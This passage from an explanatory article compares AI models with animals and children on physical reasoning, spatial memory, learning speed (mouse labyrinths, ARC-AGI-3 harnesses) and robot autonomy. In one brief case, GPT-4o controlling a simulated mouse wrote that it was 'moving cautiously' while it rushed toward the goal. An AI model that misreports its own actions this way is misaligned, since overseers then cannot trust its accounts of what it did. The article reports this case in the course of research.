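The models passed some of the tasks in levels 1 and 2 and a few in levels 5, 6 and 8, but scored close to zero on most of the harder levels. The children did better on every level, and the models never beat the ten best agents from the competition. The team then repeated the first three levels with a worked example, to match the two-minute video the children watched. This made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, reaching the lower end of the children's range, while Gemini got worse on both. Each model had only 12 trials per level, so a single trial changes the score by about eight percentage points.

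Mecattaf and colleagues are frank about how much harder the models' version of the task was:

- The models saw one still picture per script. A model that turned 180 degrees never saw what it had turned past, so it could miss a reward that was directly to its right.
- They could send at most 30 scripts per trial, while children could act at every moment until time ran out.
- Children could learn over the course of 40 arenas. The models started each one afresh, because keeping all the pictures in memory would have cost too much.
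- Steering was crude. Momentum carried the ball further than the number of steps in the command, and models often lined up almost correctly and then just missed.

The instructions made the last problem worse by forbidding turns of less than 25 degrees. A model facing 12 degrees to one side of a reward 15 steps away would pass more than three steps to the side of it by going straight ahead. To correct its aim, the model had to turn 42 degrees one way and 30 degrees back, using two of its 30 scripts.

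Poor steering also limits what the harder levels can measure. A model that reaches a visible ball only half the time can't be expected to reach a hidden one more often, however well it remembers where the ball went. The near-zero scores in causal reasoning could reflect a lack of causal reasoning or steering errors, such as driving past the tool. The study shows that the models couldn't use what they knew about objects to act successfully with these controls, and that children could manage the same tasks with better controls.

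Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so we can't use these scores to judge current systems. The tests also included no animals. Scoring below ten-year-olds doesn't show that a model is below animal level, because a ten-year-old can also outperform a cat at a computer game. A direct comparison with animals is possible in principle, since Matthias Allritz and colleagues reported in 2022 that chimpanzees could find hidden fruit in a virtual landscape.

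### Directions, maps and shortcuts

Spatial tests that need no steering avoid one of these problems. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) showed models a video walk through a simulated building, then asked them to imagine facing one landmark and give the direction of another, estimate distances, and pick the correct map from four. In two other tasks, the models moved through the building themselves, either to retrace the route or to find a shortcut after a walk with detours.

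In the moving tasks, a successful trial is scored as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, so a model that takes a route twice as long as necessary gets 50 per cent. A model that doesn't reach the goal gets zero.

| Task, seen from a first-person view | People | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a landmark | 82.8% | 32.0% | 25% |
| Distances between landmarks | 83.2% | 36.5% | 25% |
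| Choosing the right map | 96.6% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Retracing the route | not tested | 6.6% | 0% |
| Finding a shortcut | not tested | 6.4% | 0% |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that such models fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals. But no animals took the tests, so the results show only that the models scored far below people. Rats might also score low on the shortcut task, which comes from the same tradition as Tolman's sunburst maze, where animals seldom did better than chance.

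The study's best feature is that it presented most tasks in more than one form. When the team replaced the first-person view with a map drawn in text characters, GPT-4o's score for retracing the route rose from 6.6 to 27.5 per cent. The difference was larger in a test of spatial memory, in which blocks light up one after another and the subject has to choose the right sequence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.5 per cent with pictures and 97.5 per cent with text, close to the human score of 100. It could evidently remember a sequence of places, but had much of its trouble identifying those places in the pictures.

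Some tasks remained difficult when presented as text. GPT-4o solved only about one in five mazes drawn in characters, even though it was given the whole maze. With pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the best model recognised a rotated shape 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 78.5 per cent for people. The results from this generation of models therefore reflect both weak vision and some real weakness in spatial reasoning, and how much each contributes depends on the task.

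### Putting household events in order

LeCun argues that language models can't predict what an action will do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with newer models in *ENACT*. They took recordings of a simulated robot doing 29 household activities and picked out the moments when something changed, such as a hand grasping a drill. From these they made 8,972 questions of two kinds. In one, the model gets the opening picture and the ordered list of actions, and has to put the later pictures in order. In the other, it gets the pictures in order and has to put the actions in order.

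The table shows the percentage of neighbouring steps that were consistent with each other, so a nearly correct ordering gets partial credit.

| Pictures, including the first | GPT-5, sorting pictures | People, sorting pictures | GPT-5, sorting actions | People, sorting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.6 | 93.6 | 86.3 | 92.1 |
| 6 | 64.2 | 93.9 | 68.8 | 94.3 |
| 10 | 46.9 | 95.1 | 55.3 | 96.3 |

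GPT-5's scores fall partly because longer sequences are harder to guess. With three pictures, only two need sorting, so a guess is right half the time, while nine pictures have 362,880 possible orders. But people face the same increase in possible orders, and their scores don't fall at all. GPT-5 could evidently relate a single action to its result fairly well, but it lost track as changes accumulated.

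The models found it easier to sort actions than pictures. Wang and colleagues think this is because sorting actions is closer to reasoning in text about what has already happened, while sorting pictures requires imagining what will happen. They also found signs that the models relied on familiar examples. Models did better when the robot used its right hand, and GPT-5 mini did much worse when the camera had an unusual height or lens, even though changing the lens doesn't change the effects of an action such as opening a fridge.

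These results support the claim that language models can predict the effects of actions, but unreliably over more than a few steps. They count against the stronger claim that the models can't do it at all. Like the arena study, ENACT reports no animal score, and a cat couldn't take the test because it requires a list of numbers as the answer.

### How prediction error becomes surprise

Many video models don't answer questions or control a body, so researchers test them with a different method, *violation of expectation*, which they borrowed from Baillargeon's studies of babies. They show the model two videos that are identical except that something impossible happens in one, and measure which it predicts worse. The Brighton researchers used a form of this method when they tested cats with a favourite toy.

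The measure of surprise is the prediction error. The model receives the beginning of a video and predicts what comes next, and the program compares the prediction with what the video contains. In a model like V-JEPA, which predicts summaries instead of pixels, the comparison is between the predicted summary and the summary of the real frames. If *E* is the average error over a video, the score for a pair is

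*S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible)

Any positive score counts as correct. A model that responds at random will be right in half of the pairs.

In a hidden-object trial, for example, the possible video shows a ball rolling behind a screen and coming out on the other side. In the impossible video, the ball never comes out. Each video has 16 frames, and the model gets the first eight, which end with the ball out of sight. It divides each later pair of frames into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, so it makes 4 × 196 = 784 predictions. Suppose the ball ought to appear in 20 of those patches. The errors below are invented, but the calculation is the real one.

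| Video | Error in the 764 background patches | Error in the 20 ball patches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball never comes out | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.3102 |
| The ball comes out | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.3026 |

The model predicted a ball, but the impossible video showed bare floor, so the error in the 20 patches is high. The error is also above zero in the possible video, because a moving ball is harder to predict than a floor. The score is 0.3102 − 0.3026 = +0.0076, and the model passes.

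The margin is small because the 20 patches make up less than 3 per cent of the picture. A network's summary of one patch also depends on the rest of the scene, so the background errors in the two videos needn't be equal. If the background error in the possible video were 0.31 instead of 0.30, that video's average error would rise to 0.3123. The score would then be −0.0021 and the model would fail, even though its response to the missing ball would be the same.

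A model can also pass or fail for a simpler reason. If it predicts all moving objects poorly, its error will be larger whenever a ball is in view, even if it predicts nothing about hidden balls. It would fail this trial and pass one in which a ball comes out from behind a screen that had no ball behind it. IntPhys, an early test of this kind, therefore groups its videos in fours. Each group has two possible and two impossible videos that show the same objects in different combinations, so such a bias helps in one pair and hurts in the other.

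### V-JEPA and impossible events

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, a team mainly at Meta that included LeCun, applied the method to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They had trained the model on ordinary videos, with no examples from the tests. It picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, and in 66 per cent and 62 per cent on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel.

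Untrained networks of the same design did little better than guessing, so V-JEPA had learned something relevant from video. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still scored above chance. The team takes this as evidence that a system can learn basic physics without built-in knowledge of it, and as a challenge to psychologists who think babies are born with some knowledge of objects. The result shows that one system can learn it this way, but babies may learn it differently.

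When a smaller version of V-JEPA was tested on one physical principle at a time, it scored 86, 71 and 72 per cent on three tests of object permanence, against 51 to 54 per cent for untrained networks. It did no better than untrained networks at detecting when one solid object passed through another or when objects collided in a physically impossible way. On the private test set of IntPhys, the full model matched or beat people recruited online. Both the model and the people did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

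For each model and each principle, the team tried several lengths of video as the starting context and reported the best score. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it makes every score somewhat higher than a single attempt would. The comparison with language models is less fair. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL scored close to chance, but they were tested on their written answers to a question about two videos, not on their prediction errors. Garrido and colleagues say the results don't rule out such understanding in language models.

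Scoring well on these tests also requires less than a cat needs to find a hidden toy. V-JEPA only has to make larger prediction errors on one video than on another over a few seconds, while the cat has to remember where the toy is and go there. Babies likewise pass violation-of-expectation tests months before they can search for hidden objects.

### A harder test, and video from children's heads

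IntPhys uses simple computer-generated scenes. In June 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the V-JEPA study, introduced IntPhys 2, which has realistic lighting, moving shadows and, in some videos, a moving camera. People still got 96 per cent right.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used it to test whether the right kind of video would help. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week, and compared it with three other models.

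| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, trained by Su and colleagues | 472 hours from children's heads | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | about 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | the same children's recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA, small sample | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 3,700 times as much video as the model trained on the children's recordings, but scored only two points higher. Su and colleagues suggest that watching may not be enough, and that children learn physics partly by acting and seeing what happens. They recommend training on video that also records movement and action. The results fit the doubt about LeCun's data comparison, since neither more video nor more childlike video helped much.

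But a test on which every model scores near 50 per cent is little use for comparing kinds of training, because the models are barely doing better than guessing. The recordings were also a tiny sample of what a child sees, as the team partly concedes. They covered about 3 per cent of the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake. The firm result is that V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys didn't carry over to more realistic scenes, which people judged without such difficulty.

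### Where in the picture the surprise arises

Averaging the errors might also make a model fail. When the camera moves, every patch changes, so a small violation could disappear among the other errors, as in the ball example. Su and colleagues noticed that the surprise curves for possible and impossible videos were so similar that noise could determine the result.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked this by marking the patches and moments in which each violation is visible and calculating the score only there. In one pair of videos, a V-JEPA model scored −0.0169 (wrong) over the whole picture and +0.0691 (right) in the marked patches. In another pair, it was right over the whole picture, by less than 0.001, but wrong in the marked patches.

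They compared both scores for that model on 150 pairs of simple animated scenes:

- 47 pairs were right by both scores.
- 24 were right only in the marked patches.
- 19 were right only over the whole picture.
- 60 were wrong by both.

The two ways of scoring disagreed on 29 per cent of the pairs. The model, an early version of one trained on infants' head-camera video, got 47 per cent right in the marked patches and 44 per cent over the whole picture. Neither score was better than guessing, and the finished version also stayed near 50 per cent. In this model, averaging over the whole picture wasn't hiding a general ability.

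The check changed the scores of other models considerably. The model that Su and colleagues had trained on children's recordings scored about 80 per cent on continuity, the principle that objects move along unbroken paths, but only 54 per cent in the marked patches. Most of its apparent success must therefore have come from something other than the violation. The score of a larger V-JEPA model trained on two million internet videos rose from about 68 to 73 per cent, which is better evidence that it had learned the principle.

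The marked patches aren't a perfect measure either. In one example, three models had a larger error for the possible video than for the impossible one, exactly where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suspect that the possible video contained a moving object that was missing from the impossible one, but they haven't confirmed it. If they are right, the models were responding to movement, and even a localised error can be high because a scene is hard to predict rather than because it is impossible. Tests that record whether a cat walks to the right box don't seem to have this problem.

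### Drawing what happens next

A model that generates video can give a fuller answer because it has to show where the hidden object went. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark that uses this. It has 150 types of animated scene, 90 about object permanence and 60 about solid objects blocking one another, falling or colliding. Each model received the first half of a clip, usually two and a half seconds, with a written description, and generated the rest. The team compared 14 models on 300 questions.

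Twenty raters watched pairs of results and chose the better one, or neither. The team converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, the expected share of comparisons it wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two commercial models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first at 1724. The team's model, PWM-WROP, came third at 1680. Among models that continue a video directly from its last frame, the next best was Grok Imagine at 1457. With a gap of about 223 points, raters should prefer PWM-WROP's version to Grok Imagine's 78 per cent of the time.

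These figures show how videos compare with each other, not how often a model succeeds, so a physically impossible video can win if the other one is worse. Raters also considered how natural the movement looked and how well it matched the description. Seven of the models edit the clip they receive frame by frame, so they can't easily show anything that happens after it ends. Their middling and low ratings may reflect this limit more than a poor understanding of hidden objects.

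The failures that Zhang and colleagues describe are more informative than the ratings. In one scene, three coloured balls roll side by side into a tunnel, but Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced four balls at the other end, out of their lanes. In another, a screen moves in front of three objects. Seedance 2.5 drew an oversized screen over an empty part of the scene, and the objects appeared out of nowhere when it moved away. Raters still placed Seedance fourth of the 14 models.

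PWM-WROP got both scenes right, but it had trained on 1.5 million clips from the same 150 types of scene, with different colours, lighting and arrangements. Morgan's canon applies here as it did to Tony, who learned to open one gate reliably after a lot of practice. The training didn't help equally with everything it covered. PWM-WROP came first for objects behind a moving screen but eighth for collisions. A test on types of scene that were not in its training would be much better evidence that PWM-WROP had learned object permanence.

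One scene closely resembles the invisible displacement tests that cats usually fail. A ball lies under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable, which makes half a turn. Seedance animated the turn correctly but then lifted the wrong cup, the one now at the front. PWM-WROP followed the ball to the back. Seedance may have lost track of the ball or simply chosen the place where the ball was last visible, and the same two explanations would be open if a dog made this mistake.

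## Can AI learn an unfamiliar task as fast as an animal?

The video model PWM-WROP followed a hidden ball round a turntable after training on 1.5 million clips, but an animal often has to learn something new with much less practice. The best AI models can now work out some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. However, they usually lose what they learned when the session ends, whereas a mouse can remember a maze for weeks.

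### How mice learned a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the animal alone overnight. The maze was a tree of corridors with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. At one dead end, a port released a drop of water when the mouse poked it, then stayed dry for 90 seconds. Ten mice had no other source of water. Nobody trained them, and a mouse that took a wrong turn found out only when it reached a dead end.

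All ten mice found the water within about 33 minutes. At first, the trip from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of moves from one junction to the next. After about ten rewards, wrong turns had fallen to about a third of their original rate, and late in the night about three-quarters of the trips took the shortest route. When the team rotated the maze by 180 degrees, so that any scent trail would lead to the opposite end, three of the four mice tested still went to the water first, so they weren't simply following a trail.

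The shortest route requires six correct choices, each among three options, or 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. In a standard laboratory task, a mouse must turn a wheel right when a light appears on the left, and left when it appears on the right. This rule is only one bit, but a mouse needs about 10,000 trials over several weeks to learn it and still makes many mistakes.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that mice learn about 6,000 times faster in the labyrinth than with the wheel, at 10 bits an hour against less than one bit a month. This overstates the difference, because it counts only the time spent in the labyrinth but every hour of the month. If a mouse practises with the wheel for an hour a day, the ratio drops to about 300. Counting rewards instead of hours avoids the problem. A mouse needs perhaps 5,000 rewards to learn one bit with the wheel, but only about one reward per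 bit in the labyrinth.

A mouse makes many more than ten attempts while earning ten rewards. It makes about 2,000 turning decisions an hour, and the thirsty mice spent 84 per cent of their time in the maze exploring. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports on mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth. Its computer models suggest that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as it did for Tolman's rats.

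Mice aren't always this quick. In another maze, described in *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took 3 to 18 days to settle on the best route. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) notes that animals often need hundreds to thousands of trials to master laboratory tasks. Mice live in tunnels but don't turn steering wheels in the wild, which probably explains much of the difference.

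### How many attempts artificial learners need

A reinforcement learning program can learn a maze in fewer runs if it plans. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a 1990 experiment by Rich Sutton. One program learned only from its actual moves and needed about 25 runs through a simple maze to come close to the best route. A second program also built a model of the maze and practised 50 imagined moves after every real one, and it needed about three runs. The maze was too different from the labyrinth for us to compare three runs with ten rewards, but the experiment shows that a learner can replace some experience with computation.

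Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, put an artificial agent in a simulated copy of the mouse labyrinth. It learns to predict the result of each move, and switches between exploring and heading for places where it expects water. The agent recalculates its map of those places only once every 50 visits, while every thirsty mouse found the water in fewer than 17. However, the team designed the agent to study exploration, not to match the mice's learning speed. Agents reached the water fastest when they had only a 2.5 to 5 per cent chance of switching to water-seeking at each exploratory step. Those that switched more often kept following an incomplete map. The mice's constant wandering may therefore partly explain why they learn quickly.

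*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) directly compared mice with AI agents on a different task. Eight mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any it caught. The team trained an agent with a world model in a simulation of the same arena. After 100,000 steps, or about seven hours of simulated time, the agent reached the goal uncaught in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with 86 per cent for the mice. The mice avoided the robot after a single blast of air, whereas agents typically needed several.

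The agent also took more risks, but this reflects its rewards more than its learning. It lost one point for a blast and gained one for getting the water, so a dangerous short cut could be worth taking. When Han and colleagues made bad experiences count 200 times as much and penalised uncertainty, the agent began to wait at the entrance about as often as the mice did. They also let GPT-4o control the simulated mouse in a few trials, and it rushed in after writing that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal".

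### Intelligence as efficiency

In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", the computer scientist François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or handwritten rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this standard, a mouse that learns a maze after ten rewards is more intelligent than a program that needs a million, even if both learn the same route.

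Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Ordinary language models still did badly in 2026. Reasoning models did much better from late 2024, which led to a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 and described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. There are no instructions, words or numbers. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out by acting that it is a maze, what the keys do, how the guards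 behave and what counts as winning. An easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve every game therefore doesn't mean that every person can. An attempt typically took about seven minutes.

The score depends on the number of moves. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

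(*h*/*a*)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. An AI that needs 20 moves where the person needed 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Later levels count for more. A score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the AI solved 60 per cent of the games. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions that affect the game count as moves.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

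In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. In July the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two set-ups use different *harnesses*. A harness is the program around a model that shows it each picture, carries out the move it chooses and determines what it can see of earlier turns. The model's parameters stay the same. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, so it loses any reasoning it leaves out of them by the next turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses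 the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with it set to the maximum. Being able to keep its earlier work evidently helped Astra more than extra thinking at each turn. TNW also corrects a comparison it had printed between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent in the same harness.

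ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking without having to rely on notes.

Some harnesses add knowledge of their own. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game but stayed at 0.0 on a further game. The foundation concluded that scores from a harness tuned to particular games mostly reflect the work of the people who built it. OpenAI's adapter manages memory for long conversations of any kind, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it contains strategies for games.

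### Fewer moves than people

In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a demanding standard because the median covers only people who finished the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. In a statement that OpenAI published with the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra's result effectively human parity on this benchmark.

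*Schema* (2026) reports a similar result for a harness of that name running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The system finished all 25 public games with 57 per cent of the moves people needed. This is weaker evidence because the public games are easier than the private ones and developers can study them in advance. For the same reasons, ARC Prize doesn't count scores on them as progress.

Astra needed few moves but a lot of computation. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. Sutton's 1990 planning program also saved real moves by doing more calculation for each one. This trade-off makes sense where moves are risky or slow, as they are for a robot, but less sense for a mouse, whose food limits how much energy its brain can use.

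### What the games show about pattern recognition

ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly good test of the claim that language models solve only problems close to their training data. The foundation kept 110 games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones. It also checked whether any games were too similar to each other. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

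A model can still benefit from practice on games of the same general kind. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the older ARC puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one, it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the color code ARC puzzles use, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. OpenAI may likewise have trained Astra on many invented games, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

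But Astra couldn't have learned the rules of a private game from such practice. It had to discover them by playing, and did so in fewer moves than most of the people who succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models only match new inputs to similar old examples, unless "similar" is defined so broadly that people who draw on their experience of other games are only matching too. The scores aren't evidence about whether Astra thinks as people do.

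They also count against LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the results of their actions. Astra used a shorthand it made up as it went along to write down where objects were, how they interacted, and which moves to make in what order. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program for tu93 that compared its predictions with what happened.

LeCun could reply that he has always made an exception for symbols. A grid game has exact rules, and the same move always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself warns that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

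No animal has played these games, and a mouse would surely do terribly, given how long mice take to connect a light with a wheel. The labyrinth and ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't show whether mice or models learn faster in general. Mice learn places and dangers quickly, while Astra quickly learns the rules of small symbolic worlds.

### Learning that lasts

Playing a game does not change Astra's parameters. What Astra learns is held in its notes and the conversation record, and the Standard harness keeps the notes only until the game ends. If Astra played the same game later without them, it would have to learn it again.

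Mice remember what they learn. Some of the mice that Zheng and colleagues tested were mutants born without a neocortex or a hippocampus, which researchers usually credit with fast learning and memory. Even these mice learned the labyrinth within hours and remembered it over several weeks, though they explored less efficiently and so took longer to start improving. Mice can also apply experience from one maze to another. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned four mazes in turn. By the fourth, they completed many trials per session from the start, although this may partly reflect familiarity with the routine.

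Developers could update a model's parameters after every session, but new learning tends to damage old learning, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a network with two parameters outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both parameters are 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. The network is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only *w*₁ affects this output, so training raises it to 3, and the old input now gives 4. The values *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would get both right, but training reaches them only if it keeps including the old example along with the new one.

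Researchers in *continual learning* try to prevent such damage. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts by ordinary further training, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the few parameters in a special memory layer that were most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent. A system that learned every day would still have to keep such losses much smaller.

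Another approach is to store experiences outside the parameters and look them up when they become useful. *Latent learning* (2025) tests this idea with mazes based on Tolman's experiments. Each maze contains 20 objects. During training, the agent has to find 15 of them and only passes the other five, which later become goals. The paper argues that agents reuse such incidental experience poorly when they store what they learn only in parameters, and that a memory of past episodes can make up for this.

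Many software agents already use a simpler method, saving notes to a file and reading them in the next session. This works for facts that fit in a sentence, such as which key opens a door. It is less promising for skills like balancing a cup, which people can't put into words either. The agent also has to find the right notes among everything else it has saved and spend time reading them.

### Pretraining as evolution

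Defenders of language models often say it is unfair to compare learning speeds by counting a model's training but ignoring an animal's evolution. They compare *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to evolution, and only what happens afterwards to an animal's learning.

The mouse experiments support what this argument claims about animals. Rosenberg and colleagues found that every mouse followed nearly the same rules at junctions, such as preferring to go forward and to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse that followed these rules and remembered only its last move explored about 87 per cent as efficiently as the real ones. The rules may well be innate. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice also learn the shortest way to a shelter before anything has threatened them, and don't need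 experience to prefer a short escape route. Han and colleagues likewise think evolution explains why one blast of air was enough.

Artificial learners can acquire a similar head start. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes agents that went through thousands of generations of simulated evolution and learning in random mazes. They could then shorten their route through a new maze within a few attempts. *Been There, Done That* (2018) trained an agent at length on simple versions of the water maze, in which a swimmer looks for a hidden platform. After finding a new goal once, the agent could return to it by an almost direct route. Its parameters were frozen at the time, so all the new learning was in its memory. Rodents typically need up to five sessions to reach their best performance in the real water maze, according to *CheeseBench*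 (2026), though the real maze is a much harder task.

The comparison with evolution is less convincing when it comes to the knowledge pretraining provides. A mouse inherits no map of any particular maze, whereas a model is pretrained on a large part of what people have written, including programming manuals and discussions of thousands of games. Pretraining is more like evolution, schooling and a library combined. Astra therefore starts a new game with far more relevant knowledge than a mouse brings to a maze, and perhaps more than most of the human testers had.

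The system's fast learning is still real, and an employer or user has no reason to care where the head start came from. But a low number of moves is not, on its own, evidence of a better learning method. Chollet's definition accounts for the head start by measuring skill gained relative to both prior knowledge and experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 scores only the moves. Its games leave out language and familiar symbols, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it.

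Evolution also produced animals that keep learning throughout their lives. A pretrained model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developers train it again, so if pretraining is analogous to evolution, most current models have no equivalent of the learning a mouse carries from its first night in the maze to its second.

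## How much do robots do without people?

A robot that learns slowly can still be useful if its developers train it in advance and it then works unaided. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, reports that its robots' success rates are often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks and 60 to 80 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Driverless taxis carry passengers across whole cities. But people still step in when something goes wrong, and companies reveal much less about how often this happens than about what their robots can do.

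### Success rates and hours between interventions

Most robotics papers report a success rate, the share of repeated attempts in which the robot finishes a task. The result depends heavily on what researchers count as finishing. When Physical Intelligence tests a robot on making espresso, the robot has to grind and tamp the coffee, lock the filter into the machine and serve the cup within 200 seconds, and a spill counts as failure. In other tests the company gives credit for each step, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink scores about 50 per cent. An average of 50 per cent could then come from a robot that always does half the job or one that does the whole job half the time.

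Researchers test whether a robot can cope with something new by keeping certain rooms, objects or tasks out of its training and then trying it on those. These are different tests, so a robot that works in a new kitchen may still fail at a new task.

The most useful figure for a robot at work is the average time between interventions, which is the hours it worked divided by the number of times a person had to help. A success rate measures how often a robot completes a task unassisted, not how long it can keep working, so a robot with a high success rate can still need frequent help. If a coffee robot takes three minutes per drink and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, it makes 20 attempts an hour and fails once an hour on average. Somebody has to stay nearby, so the café saves less labour than one might expect from the success rate.

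### What a demonstration video can hide

A video of a robot may not show that a person is controlling it. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a clip of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand moving at the edge of the picture, and Musk added that Optimus couldn't yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event while employees remotely controlled much of what they did.

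A company can also film many attempts and publish the best one. A robot that succeeds 41 per cent of the time has a 79 per cent chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, and more than 99 per cent in ten. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that their software, which controls a simulated household robot, completed 40.9 per cent of its trials. The figure rose to 79.5 per cent when they kept only the best result that any version had achieved from each starting position, which they acknowledge is cherry-picking.

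Finally, the company can prepare the room. Brooks has complained about "homes" that are really film sets, and even a small change can matter. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), by another team working on the same simulated tasks, describes a tray of bacon in a fridge. In seven of ten test cases, the tray was about 41 centimetres lower than in any of the 199 training demonstrations, so the robot had to reach somewhere it had never been shown. A film crew could avoid this problem by placing the tray at a height used in training.

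### Tidying unfamiliar homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested two-armed robots on wheels in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They received one short command for each task and chose the steps themselves, such as which cup to pick up first. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. Across ten trials of each task, the robots consistently made good progress in all three homes.

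A comparison in mock kitchens and bedrooms is more convincing, because the team could control the conditions. They trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, and performance generally improved as the number rose. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms, so for these chores at least, working somewhere new made little difference. The robot still had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was meant to wipe, and it sometimes strayed from its task to open and close a drawer several times.

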